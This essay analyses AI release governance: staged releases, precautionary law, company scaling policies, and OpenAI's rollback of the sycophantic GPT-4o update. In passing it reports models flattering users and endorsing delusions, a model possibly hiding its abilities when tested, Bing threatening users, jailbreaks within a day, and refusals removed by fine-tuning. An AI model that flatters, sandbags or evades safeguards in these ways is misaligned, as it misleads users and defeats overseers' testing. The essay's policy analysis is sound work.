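OpenAI had trained the larger gpt-oss model to refuse dangerous requests, so ordinary tests would have revealed little about its worst uses. To test for these, the company fine-tuned the model as a well-equipped attacker might. It removed the tendency to refuse, then trained the model to perform as well as possible on biological and cybersecurity tasks. The model could browse the web for the biological tasks and use programming tools for the cybersecurity tasks.

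OpenAI's researchers compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that the company had judged to be below its threshold for "high" capability in both biology and cybersecurity. The altered gpt-oss performed worse than o3. It might have slightly increased the biological capabilities available from open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI published the weights partly because of these results.

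This test addresses a weakness of staging through an API, which cannot show what people will do once they can alter the weights. It also follows Kapoor and colleagues in comparing a new model with those already available. Its main limitation is that OpenAI had to guess how attackers would proceed. Attackers have years to look for a better fine-tuning method, and may later combine the model with tools that did not exist in 2025. The true worst case may therefore be more dangerous than the test's estimate.

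OpenAI's standard did not bind other developers. Chinese companies also publish the weights of leading models, and in 2026 their decisions strongly influenced how soon advanced abilities became available to everyone.

### The adaptation buffer

If others can reproduce a model, withholding it only delays its spread, as OpenAI found with GPT-2. Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and former member of OpenAI's board, calls the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. She argued in 2025 that governments should use this period to prepare, because permanently preventing a capability's spread would require increasingly intrusive controls as it became cheaper to reproduce.

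In 2023, Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown explained why new AI abilities usually appear first at a few large companies and spread later. Better chips and training methods make it cheaper to build a model of a given ability, so more developers can afford one. The same improvements let the richest developers build even better models.

The length of the buffer depends on the model's initial cost, how fast that cost falls, and the budget of the developer trying to match it. If a model costs *C* to build today and the cost falls by a factor of *r* each year, a developer with a budget of *B* must wait ln(*C*/*B*)/ln(*r*) years. For example, if the model costs $100 million and the cost falls to a third each year, a developer with $1 million must wait just over four years, one with $30 million about 13 months, and one with $70 million about four months.

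If the developer with $70 million publishes its weights, the buffer ends after four months for everyone, including people who could never have trained the model. The buffer's length therefore depends mainly on the best-funded developer willing to publish. Theft could shorten it further, as could training a new model on the first one's answers.

In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that open models were four months behind the leading closed ones. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that two leading Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. The cyber estimate is more useful to someone defending computer networks, because the lag in a particular field may be shorter or longer than the general lag.

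Defenders may have more or less time than either figure. An open-weight model may match a closed one on tests but do worse in a real attack, and attackers need time to learn how to use it. But a developer may discover an ability months before it tells anyone. Defenders outside the company lose that time unless the developer warns them or gives them early access, as some developers did with cyber-capable models in 2026.

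### What defenders can do in four to seven months

Within a few months, a software company can use a new model to search its own code for flaws, repair the most serious ones and, if its products update automatically, deliver the repairs quickly. A business can require a second proof of identity at login, check that its backups work and disconnect old machines from the internet.

The schedule is tight even for this work. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for software flaws, normally gives a product's maker 90 days to fix one. If the maker meets the deadline, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details, to give users time to install the fix. If finding the flaw takes 30 days, the whole process takes 150 days, or about five months. A defender would miss a four-month deadline but meet a seven-month one with two months to spare.

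Many users also take longer than 30 days to install a fix. Microsoft released a fix for the flaw behind the WannaCry attack in March 2017, two months before criminals used the flaw to lock computers around the world. The attack still disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 hospital and other health trusts. Hospitals and factories often depend on old equipment that they cannot easily update, and replacing it can take years.

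Other defences depend on institutions that move slowly. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law in force. Regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccines about 11 months after the virus's genetic sequence was published, which was exceptionally fast and relied on years of earlier research. A government that started developing a vaccine only after a dangerous biological ability appeared would probably not finish before an open-weight model had the same ability. It would have to start such work before the buffer opens and use the buffer for steps it has already planned, such as distributing stocks of protective equipment.

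## 2019 to 2026: the argument over a precautionary law for AI

A government can lengthen the adaptation buffer by legally requiring developers to wait before they build or sell a more capable system. In 2017 the European Parliament resolved that AI research and commercial use should follow the precautionary principle. Castro and McLaughlin (2019) argued against such laws in *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank. They were thinking mainly of self-driving cars, face recognition and delivery robots. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the argument shifted to whether the law should let companies build more powerful general-purpose models at all.

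### The pause letter and the Statement on Superintelligence

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. According to Aguirre's *The Pause Letter* (2024), more than 30,000 people signed it. They wanted companies to develop stronger systems only "once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and their risks manageable (Fortune, 2023). They also wanted governments to impose a pause if the companies would not agree to one, but the companies did not agree and no government imposed one.

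The letter comes close to strong precaution. It goes further in one respect, because someone would also have to establish that the effects are good, which regulators require of medicines but not of most products. But it does not specify who "we" are or how confident they must be. It also combines this condition with a six-month pause, which could have ended without anyone becoming more confident. The signatories wanted outsiders to be able to verify the pause, but Fortune noted that they did not explain how.

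The institute's Statement on Superintelligence followed in October 2025. In *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Hardin (2026) defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The signatories want its development prohibited until there is both strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably".

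The Statement has no time limit, and its conditions are stricter than those of strong precaution. A developer with persuasive evidence of safety might still have to wait because scientists disagreed about it, and would also need the public's support. The Wingspread participants had also wanted an open and democratic process, but they did not give the public a veto. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the Statement, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and merely required adequate safety measures. The text does call for a prohibition, which would end if the conditions were met.

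It is unclear how scientists could reach a consensus about a kind of system nobody has built. Drug researchers can start with a low dose, but the Statement rules out even a small trial of superintelligence. Scientists could study weaker systems, as OpenAI did with the smaller versions of GPT-2, but dangerous abilities might appear only in superintelligence itself. The signatories can answer that this uncertainty is a reason to wait.

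To show public support, the institute released a poll of Americans. In it, 64% thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the current unregulated development of AI. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That does not follow, since a person can want regulation and still want their country to build superintelligence first. The 64% figure is better evidence of public support because the question resembled the Statement's first condition.

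### Approval before sale

Castro and McLaughlin describe three other proposals, which would treat AI more like medicine. The lawyer Andrew Tutt suggested an agency that would keep certain algorithms off the market until trials had proved them safe and effective. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, wanted a National Algorithms Safety Board to review and license major algorithms before companies used them. The lawyer Matthew Scherer proposed a federal agency to certify AI programs. Companies could still sell uncertified programs under his plan, but they would face stricter liability for any harm.

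In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, applied the idea to large general-purpose models in *Safe before sale*. It recommended several approval gates, with developers responsible for providing evidence of safety at each.

Unlike the two public appeals, an approval system specifies who decides, and it lets developers gather evidence in supervised trials. However, a drug company seeks approval for a drug to treat a particular illness at a particular dose, whereas a general-purpose model can write poems, diagnose rashes and find flaws in software. A trial of one use reveals little about the others. Castro and McLaughlin add that developers change their systems often and might need a new approval each time. Regulators can reduce that burden. The FDA, for example, lets makers of AI medical devices describe planned changes in advance and then make them without a new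 application.

California's legislature tried a milder approach in 2024. Its bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely. Before release, developers would also have had to assess whether a model could cause critical harm, such as mass deaths or $500 million of damage, and take reasonable care to prevent it. They would not have needed an official's approval to release the model. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, still complained that the bill forced developers to engage in "speculative fiction". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

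Some supporters of precaution think even approval before sale comes too late. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* points out that thieves could steal a dangerous model while its developer is still testing it. A capable enough model might also recognise that it is being tested and hide what it can do. The centre therefore wants governments to decide which systems are too risky to build, and to require safety guarantees before development starts.

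Some of the centre's evidence also supports a less drastic remedy, a small first release with close monitoring. The centre cites Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened users, and ChatGPT, whose safeguards users bypassed within a day. These failures show that testing before release can miss problems. Only the risks that arise inside the company, such as theft, require a rule that applies before any release.

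### Does international law already require regulation?

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that governments already have a legal duty to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Experts disagree about whether AI threatens humanity's survival. The possible harm is serious and irreversible but uncertain, which is the situation that Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration addresses.
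2. Precaution has spread from environmental treaties to agreements on chemicals, biotechnology and food safety. It is therefore a general principle of international law and applies to dangerous technologies too.
3. The principle obliges states to act. In 2011 judges of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that a state must take care to prevent damage once there are "plausible indications of potential risks".
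4. Under human rights law, the right to life requires states to protect people from foreseeable threats, including those that private companies create. The European Court of Human Rights has applied this duty to a waste site and a reservoir near people's homes.
5. The court expects governments to license and supervise such dangerous activities, so they must do something similar for AI.

The fourth step matters because human rights law binds states and not companies. It gives people a way to challenge a government that fails to control a developer.

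Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that the second step is open to dispute. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel ruling on genetically modified crops observed that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle. Some scholars think the principle still applies only to the environment. The argument also falls short of strong precaution. In its 2010 judgment on pulp mills on the River Uruguay, the International Court of Justice held that a precautionary approach did not reverse the burden of proof.

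The argument is weakest when it applies the right to life to a threat that experts dispute. Engineers understand how a waste site can explode or a reservoir can flood a village, but experts do not agree on how AI would cause extinction. Druzin and colleagues also rely on a 2022 case in which the United Nations Human Rights Committee considered the threat that rising seas would pose to Australian islanders in 10 to 15 years. The case shows that the committee will consider future dangers, but most of its members found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect the islands. A government could likewise argue that it still has time to prevent a possible AI catastrophe.

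Even if the duty exists, governments have some freedom in how they fulfil it, and Druzin and colleagues leave the form of regulation to later work. A country might satisfy its duty by requiring companies to test their models and report accidents. The argument therefore supports weak precaution better than it supports a moratorium.

### What a precautionary law might cost

Castro and McLaughlin would replace precaution with an "innovation principle". They hold that nearly all innovations benefit society and pose modest, reversible risks, so governments should encourage them and regulate specific harms only when markets and existing laws cannot deal with them. A law that allowed only explainable AI, for example, would keep patients from benefiting from Deep Patient, a system at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York that learned from the records of 700,000 patients to predict diseases, including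 schizophrenia. Its developers could not easily explain its predictions, but doctors can check their accuracy by seeing who becomes ill. Castro and McLaughlin also expect approval trials to favour large companies, because startups can less easily afford them.

Castro and McLaughlin accept precaution for nuclear power, where a mistake can be catastrophic. Their dispute with the signatories of the pause letter is about whether advanced AI is more like a reactor or a delivery robot. In 2019 they dismissed the danger by citing experts who found it absurd, one of whom compared it to accidentally building a space station from Lego. They offered little argument for readers who take the possibility seriously. The fact that most innovations are harmless is also weak evidence about a technology when many of its leading researchers warn of catastrophe.

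Castro and McLaughlin are less hostile to staged permission than their paper's title suggests. In 2014, California required a driver behind the wheel when companies tested autonomous cars, and in 2018 it allowed tests without one as the technology improved. They call this approach more logical than New York's, which made companies pay for police supervision of every test.

Bronwyn Howell, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, raises a different objection in *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024). She argues that regulators designed their precautionary rules for older AI systems, such as those that score loan applications. Officials can classify these systems by their use and specify what a company has to test. Howell thinks this approach suits large language models badly because they work differently. She would regulate particular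 applications case by case instead of the models themselves.

Howell's proposal works for a bank or hospital that builds a product on a model, because a regulator can hold that organization responsible. It does little about a criminal who uses the model directly to write malicious software. Regulators can also test a model for a short list of dangerous abilities without predicting everything people will do with it. They would not be certifying the model as safe in general, which Howell has good reason to think impossible.

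### Resilience instead of restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who earlier studied the marginal risk of open weights, expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity did. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they recommend reducing uncertainty and building resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. For example, hospitals could keep better backups, and companies that make DNA could screen orders for dangerous sequences. They argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. According to the law journal Jotwell, their argument does not apply to laws against present harms, such as deepfakes.

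Kapoor develops the case in the institute's later essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. He argues that keeping dangerous AI in a few hands is brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads defences across society. The history of GPT-2 and LLaMA supports him, since one group of students was enough to defeat the restrictions on GPT-2 and one leak was enough to defeat those on LLaMA.

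According to Stephen Downes's summary, Kapoor considers an intervention extraordinary if it tends to restrict activity because of anticipated harm, limits people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal governance. The first criterion is too broad to count against precaution by itself. Mandatory drug trials also restrict a product before it has harmed anyone, and they have been a normal part of American law for decades.

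*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that AI could have gradual effects at first and still turn out to be unlike earlier technologies. Resilience is also difficult because many institutions need longer to prepare than the adaptation buffer allows. Kapoor accepts that resilience requires action from many more people than restriction does, and that governments have been reluctant to invest in it. He warns that if they continue to neglect it, they may have to adopt harsher and less effective measures.

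Restriction and resilience can also support each other. A staged release gives a software company time to fix its products, and the fixes make the next stage less dangerous. But resilience cannot help after a harm from which nobody recovers, so someone who believes AI could cause extinction will still want a way to prevent that harm.

### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which about 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma". If governments act early on limited evidence, their rules may prove ineffective or unnecessary. If they wait for better evidence, a sudden advance may leave society unprepared or make some harms impossible to prevent.

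A simple invented example shows what the choice depends on. Suppose a rule costs 1 and fully prevents a harm of 50, and there is a 5% chance that the danger is real. Without the rule, the expected loss is 0.05 × 50 = 2.5, so acting now is better than never acting. The government could also wait, and adopt the rule only if evidence of the danger appears in time. If the danger is real, let *q* be the chance that this happens. The expected cost of waiting is then

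0.05 × [*q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × 50].

This is less than 1, the cost of acting now, only if *q* is greater than about 0.61. Two people who agree about the size of the danger can therefore disagree about whether to wait if one trusts the warning system more. The example assumes that there are no false alarms and that a late rule works as well as an early one. If either assumption fails, waiting becomes less attractive.

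Governments can ease the dilemma by making early warnings more likely, for example by requiring companies to report accidents. They can also prepare rules that take effect only when specified evidence appears. The *International AI Safety Report* describes early-warning systems and risk management frameworks of this kind, and notes that some frameworks require developers to provide evidence of safety before release.

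Ethics Unwrapped, an educational programme at the University of Texas at Austin, doubts that the precautionary principle helps at all with AI, arguing that experts disagree so much that the evidence may not be strong enough to trigger it. But on Randall's account, a remedy needs less evidence to justify it if it will produce useful evidence itself. Disputed warnings may therefore justify mandatory testing even if they are too weak to justify a permanent ban.

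### How precautionary is European law?

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. The Act's duties vary with the kind of AI:

| Kind of AI | Example | Main duty | Check before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practice | Certain kinds of social scoring | Nobody may sell or use it | None, because it is illegal |
| High-risk system | Software that ranks job applicants | Manage risks, keep records and allow human oversight | Usually by the company itself |
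| System that could mislead people | A chatbot | Tell people that they are dealing with AI | None |
| General-purpose model | A large language model | Document the model and summarise its training data | None |
| General-purpose model with systemic risk | One of the most powerful language models | Also test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents | The company assesses the risks and notifies the Commission |

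Most other AI, such as spam filters, has no specific duties.

The Act is less strict than some critics suggest. Howell writes that high-risk applications must pass a rigorous testing and approval process. The tests are extensive, but for most of these applications the company checks its own compliance and no official approves the sale. She also describes a companion law on liability, which the European Commission abandoned in 2025. A July 2026 amendment postponed the main duties for high-risk systems until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

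The rules for the most powerful models are precautionary in a different way. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. The developer's duties therefore begin before anyone has found a dangerous ability in the model. The amount of computation is only a rough guide to danger, but developers can measure it in advance. A developer may try to show that its model does not pose systemic risk, so it bears part of the burden of proof.

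A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how companies can meet these duties. Meta declined to sign it. The code expressly recognises the precautionary principle, particularly where scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment of a systemic risk. Signatories agree to proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, using criteria they set themselves within the code's requirements.

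The code lists staged access as one example of a safeguard, alongside others such as filtering a model's answers and training it to refuse certain requests. Staged access can include limiting who may use an API and initially withholding the weights from public download. Companies must choose appropriate safeguards, but they do not have to stage every release.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and evaluate a model through an API or its source code, either itself or through independent experts. If an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, the Commission can require the company to reduce that risk. It can also restrict a model's sale, withdraw it from the market or order a recall. A company that refuses to comply faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover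 or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers fit weak precaution because they let officials act before a catastrophe confirms the risk. A company does not need the Commission's permission to release a model, so the powers fall short of strong precaution.

The Act's duties for general-purpose AI apply mainly to models that a company puts on the European market. The code asks companies to start assessing risks during development, but a company that keeps a powerful model for its own use may fall outside the law. The company then decides, largely by its own rules, whether to limit that use and when the model is ready for release.

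## 2023 to early 2026: companies set conditions for release

Between 2023 and early 2026, most leading AI developers published rules for deciding when a model is ready for release. Typically, a company names a dangerous ability and promises stronger safeguards for any model that has it. OpenAI also argued that release itself can make AI safer, because developers learn from what users do.

### OpenAI's case for iterative deployment

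Iterative deployment means releasing successive models early and often, so that developers and society learn from their use. OpenAI makes its case for this approach in *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025). The company once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at all cognitive tasks, to arrive in a sudden jump, but it now expects a series of systems, each more useful than the last. It argues that if AI improves gradually, people can learn from each model how to make the next one safer.

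Frequent releases also give society time to adapt. For example, a school that has dealt with essays from a mediocre chatbot is better prepared for essays from a good one. Wide use also exposes failures that laboratory tests miss.

In *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative said that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases models very often and changes little each time, but that some of OpenAI's systems might differ greatly from earlier ones. OpenAI partly agrees, describing lessons from earlier models as useful but not definitive for later ones. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute objected that gradual rollouts may expose the public to harmful abilities before the developer has dealt with them.

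A company can practise iterative deployment without staging any single release. Its models may improve in small steps while each one reaches every customer on the first day, so a new flaw affects everyone at once. OpenAI's statement allows for staging. If a model's risks became unacceptable, the company might offer it only to trusted users, or release technologies that the AI had developed instead of the AI itself. OpenAI also writes in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that it expects to change its plans significantly if the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment shifts. The company leaves the criteria for such decisions largely to its Preparedness Framework.

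### Was the caution over GPT-2 a mistake?

In its 2025 statement, OpenAI attributes its outsized caution over GPT-2 to its earlier view that AI progress would come in a sudden jump. On that view, a company could only practise for the jump by being extra careful with weaker systems.

Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI and helped decide how to release GPT-2, accused the company of rewriting history. Nolan reports that he praised most of the statement but said the GPT-2 release was entirely consistent with iterative deployment, because OpenAI published the model in increments and shared lessons at each step. He denied that expectations of a sudden jump to AGI had motivated this approach.

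The record mostly supports Brundage's account. The fears OpenAI listed in February 2019, such as spam and impersonation, do not depend on any theory about AGI. Six months later, OpenAI published what it had learned, including that coordination among developers was difficult but possible. His account fits the first decision less well, since OpenAI initially withheld the full model without a plan to release it in steps.

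Brundage was more concerned about future releases. He thought the passage set up a burden of proof under which people need "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" to act, and without it the company keeps releasing products. The statement does not adopt this rule outright, since it says elsewhere that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise. But its treatment of GPT-2 encourages the attitude Brundage feared. Misuse proved rare in 2019, but whether OpenAI was wrong to be cautious depends on what it could have known that February.

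### How a conditional commitment works

In a conditional commitment, a developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model reaches a certain ability. Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, recounts in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he developed the idea in 2023 with METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund that the research organisation GovAI published.

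For example, Anthropic's rule on biological and chemical weapons starts with a capability threshold. A model reaches the threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe.

Next, the company tests whether the model has this ability. Quick tests consist of biology questions. Slower studies can examine whether people perform laboratory tasks better with the model's help.

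Tests have to give a warning before a model becomes dangerous, so the company adds a safety margin. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic planned to test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for better methods. It aimed to set the warning level so that a model at that level would need about six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous threshold. A model that just misses the warning level has four times the effective compute by the next test. It then triggers the warning while still below the dangerous threshold. The margin works only if abilities grow predictably with computation and testers bring out everything the model can do.

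Anthropic requires a model that reaches the threshold to have a set of protections it calls AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. Programs called classifiers check requests and answers for dangerous content, though vetted users can get exemptions. Anthropic pays outsiders who find jailbreaks. It also limits how quickly data can leave its systems, so that a thief would need a long time to copy the model's weights, which are a large file.

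Under its original policy, Anthropic would stop developing and releasing more capable models if its safeguards were not ready, until it could protect the models adequately.

Anthropic activated ASL-3 protections in May 2025 without establishing that any model had crossed the threshold. According to Karnofsky, it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite running a large randomised trial. The company in effect accepted the burden of proof by strengthening its safeguards when it could not show that the model was safe enough without them.

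The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, rated risks from low to critical, and OpenAI acknowledged that most of the thresholds were speculative. A revision in April 2025 kept two levels, High and Critical. A model is High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, such as the deaths of thousands of people, and Critical if it could open up unprecedented routes to such harm.

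In cybersecurity, a High model might automate an entire attack on a reasonably well-protected target. A Critical model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. OpenAI first assigned this level to a model in September 2026. It requires adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also requires them during development, and under the 2025 framework it had to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would be sufficient.

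In July 2025, OpenAI also treated its ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm.

These policies base the required safeguards on a model's abilities, but they do not require a company to release the model in stages. A developer can install the required classifiers and offer the model to everyone the same day. In the earlier hospital example, by contrast, the company could expand only after it had results from real use.

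### The case for imperfect commitments

In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (December 2024), Karnofsky argued that companies should adopt conditional commitments before anyone knows how to write good ones. He contrasted AI with nuclear power, where inspectors can concentrate on the few kinds of failure that damage a reactor's core. AI could cause many kinds of harm, and the most serious concerns are about systems nobody has built. Developing mature methods for managing these risks could take decades.

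Karnofsky considered it unrealistic to wait so long for those methods, whether by delaying AI, as some people want, or by delaying regulation, as others do. He recommended that companies develop risk management as they develop products, by releasing an early version, finding its faults and improving it. Google DeepMind had called its framework exploratory, and Anthropic had described its policy as a best guess.

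Critics complained that the policies were vague. Karnofsky replied that the realistic alternative was hardly any risk management until the science matured. A company that tries to follow a flawed rule learns which tests are ambiguous and which safeguards are impractical, so he wanted critics to ask how often companies revised their policies and whether they resolved the open questions they had listed.

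Governments cannot revise laws so easily, because each change can start a new political fight. Karnofsky suggested that a law could require companies to publish risk management practices and submit to outside audits, while leaving the details to the companies. A government could also set up an expert institute that publishes advice but has limited powers, and expand those powers later if the institute earns trust.

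Karnofsky's argument gives weak precaution a practical form, since a company can act on poor evidence and correct itself later. But those revisions can also weaken a policy. Under the European Commission's guidelines, officials review precautionary measures in light of new science, whereas an AI company may also revise its policy because a competitor is ahead or a safeguard costs too much. Karnofsky disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. In January 2025 he joined Anthropic full-time to work mainly on its Responsible Scaling Policy.

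### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0 and removed the commitment to pause. Earlier versions had allowed exceptions to that commitment, though many people had understood it as unconditional. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. The second version, from October 2024, let it do so if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Karnofsky admits that Anthropic was responsible for making the commitment seem firmer than it was.

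The table summarises the main changes, most of which Williams and Freund describe.

| Subject | Before version 3.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing safeguards | Pause development and release, subject to the escape clause | No general commitment to pause |
| ASL-3 protections | Required at the biological and chemical threshold | Still required, whatever competitors do |
| Protection of weights from state-backed thieves | A commitment for more capable models | A recommendation to the whole industry |
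| AI that does AI research | First threshold at a model that can replace an entry-level remote researcher | Single threshold at a model that can compress two years of AI progress into one |
| Reporting | Mainly reports on individual models | Also an overall Risk Report every three to six months, which covers some internal models |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the change mainly as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic therefore separates what it will do on its own from what it thinks every developer should do.

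The thresholds had also proved hard to apply. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act (Anthropic, 2026). Instead, its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could not make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results did not establish that it was high. Laboratory studies took so long that stronger models were available by the time the studies ended.

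A single company may be unable to implement some of the safeguards for more capable models. Anthropic cites a RAND report which found that protecting weights from the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders thought their models had a reasonable probability of crossing the relevant thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to develop such protection in time without a pause or something close to it.

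Karnofsky adds that the prospect of a pause distorted the company's judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, so the company was under enormous pressure to conclude that the model had not. He does not think this led to any unreasonable decisions.

Williams and Freund reacted badly to the new policy at first and became more positive after studying it. They still think Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible warning that could have prompted governments to act, while a report in which the company admits high risk and justifies release anyway will attract less attention. They also fear that other companies will weaken their own commitments without publishing reports like Anthropic's new ones. In their view, Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing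 for its safety goals or required its board to approve the most capable models. But they prefer an honest policy to a promise they already thought the company was unlikely to keep.

The collective action problem is real, but every developer can use it as an excuse. In 2025, OpenAI had already reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Comparing each model only with the competition also allows the baseline level of risk to rise with each release, as it did with GPT-2. Ten releases that each raise the risk by 10% would together multiply it by about 2.6. Version 3.0 partly guards against this by requiring Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, to approve the report if Anthropic relies on such a comparison to proceed.

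Karnofsky's account of the pressure also supports outside regulation, because a company that would lose heavily if its AI were found dangerous should not be the only one deciding whether it is. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that third parties would ideally judge developers' safety arguments. For now, Anthropic mostly judges its own, because the policy requires external review of its Risk Reports only in special cases. Karnofsky explains that external review is still experimental and that truly independent reviewers are hard to find.

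The policy has continued to change. Anthropic issued three more versions by the end of May 2026.

### Correcting a model after release

Even a company that follows its release conditions may discover a danger only after releasing a model. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out how developers can prepare for this. Tests may miss a risk that appears only when a model interacts with other systems. Users may also find ways to improve a model's performance months after release, for example by connecting it to new tools.

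They describe five kinds of correction, which a developer can combine:

- blocking particular users, or admitting only approved ones;
- limiting the number of requests or customers;
- removing functions, such as fine-tuning, or filtering certain answers;
- forbidding some uses, such as control of dangerous equipment;
- withdrawing the model completely.

In one of their invented cases, a company raises the number of requests customers can send per hour. This makes it practical to run the model as an autonomous agent, and journalists discover that political groups are using such agents to destabilise a small country. The company restores the old limit for everyone except emergency services and other essential customers it has approved in advance. After several months of tracking down the abusers and improving its monitoring, it lifts the limit.

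In the second case, thieves leak another company's model, and people use it to devise attacks that get past the first company's filters. The first company considers keeping its service open to approved customers, but attackers could hack into their accounts, so it withdraws its own model from everyone. It then uses a copy of the leaked model to train better defences and restores the service.

Both responses depend on preparation. O'Brien and colleagues want a developer to decide before release what will trigger a restriction, who can order it and what customers will use instead. Contracts should state that the developer may restrict the service. Some restrictions can take effect automatically when a failure might spread faster than people can respond. After the incident, the developer repairs the model and looks for the cause.

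Withdrawal becomes harder as more people depend on a model. Microsoft shut down its offensive chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, which invented scientific facts, after three days. Few businesses had built products on either by then. A later withdrawal could endanger people who rely on the model, as in the hospital example, and the developer may lose customers to a less cautious competitor. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend common industry standards. Their scheme does not cover open-weight models.

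### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had to make such a correction in April 2025, after an update made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that it even supported delusions and destructive ideas. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

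OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the fault to changes in training. During one phase, a model writes responses, receives scores for them and becomes more likely to produce responses like those that scored well. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers to good ones. OpenAI thinks the new score and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, weakened the influence of the main score, which had limited flattery.

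Before launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests focused on direct harm by malicious users, and none of the tests that could delay a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI then ran a small A/B test, comparing the ratings and habits of users who received the update with those of other users. Those who received it seemed to like it.

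Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The testers did not identify sycophancy, and several were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI considered delaying the update over these impressions but launched it because the trial users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. That night OpenAI reduced the worst effects by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

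The small trial missed the problem because it relied on users' approval, which the flawed training had taught the model to seek. A larger trial with the same measurements would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the update. The company could have learned more by reading a sample of conversations for signs of flattery, or by asking users weeks later whether the advice had helped. It also went from the small trial to full release in about a day, which left almost no time to notice complaints at an intermediate stage.

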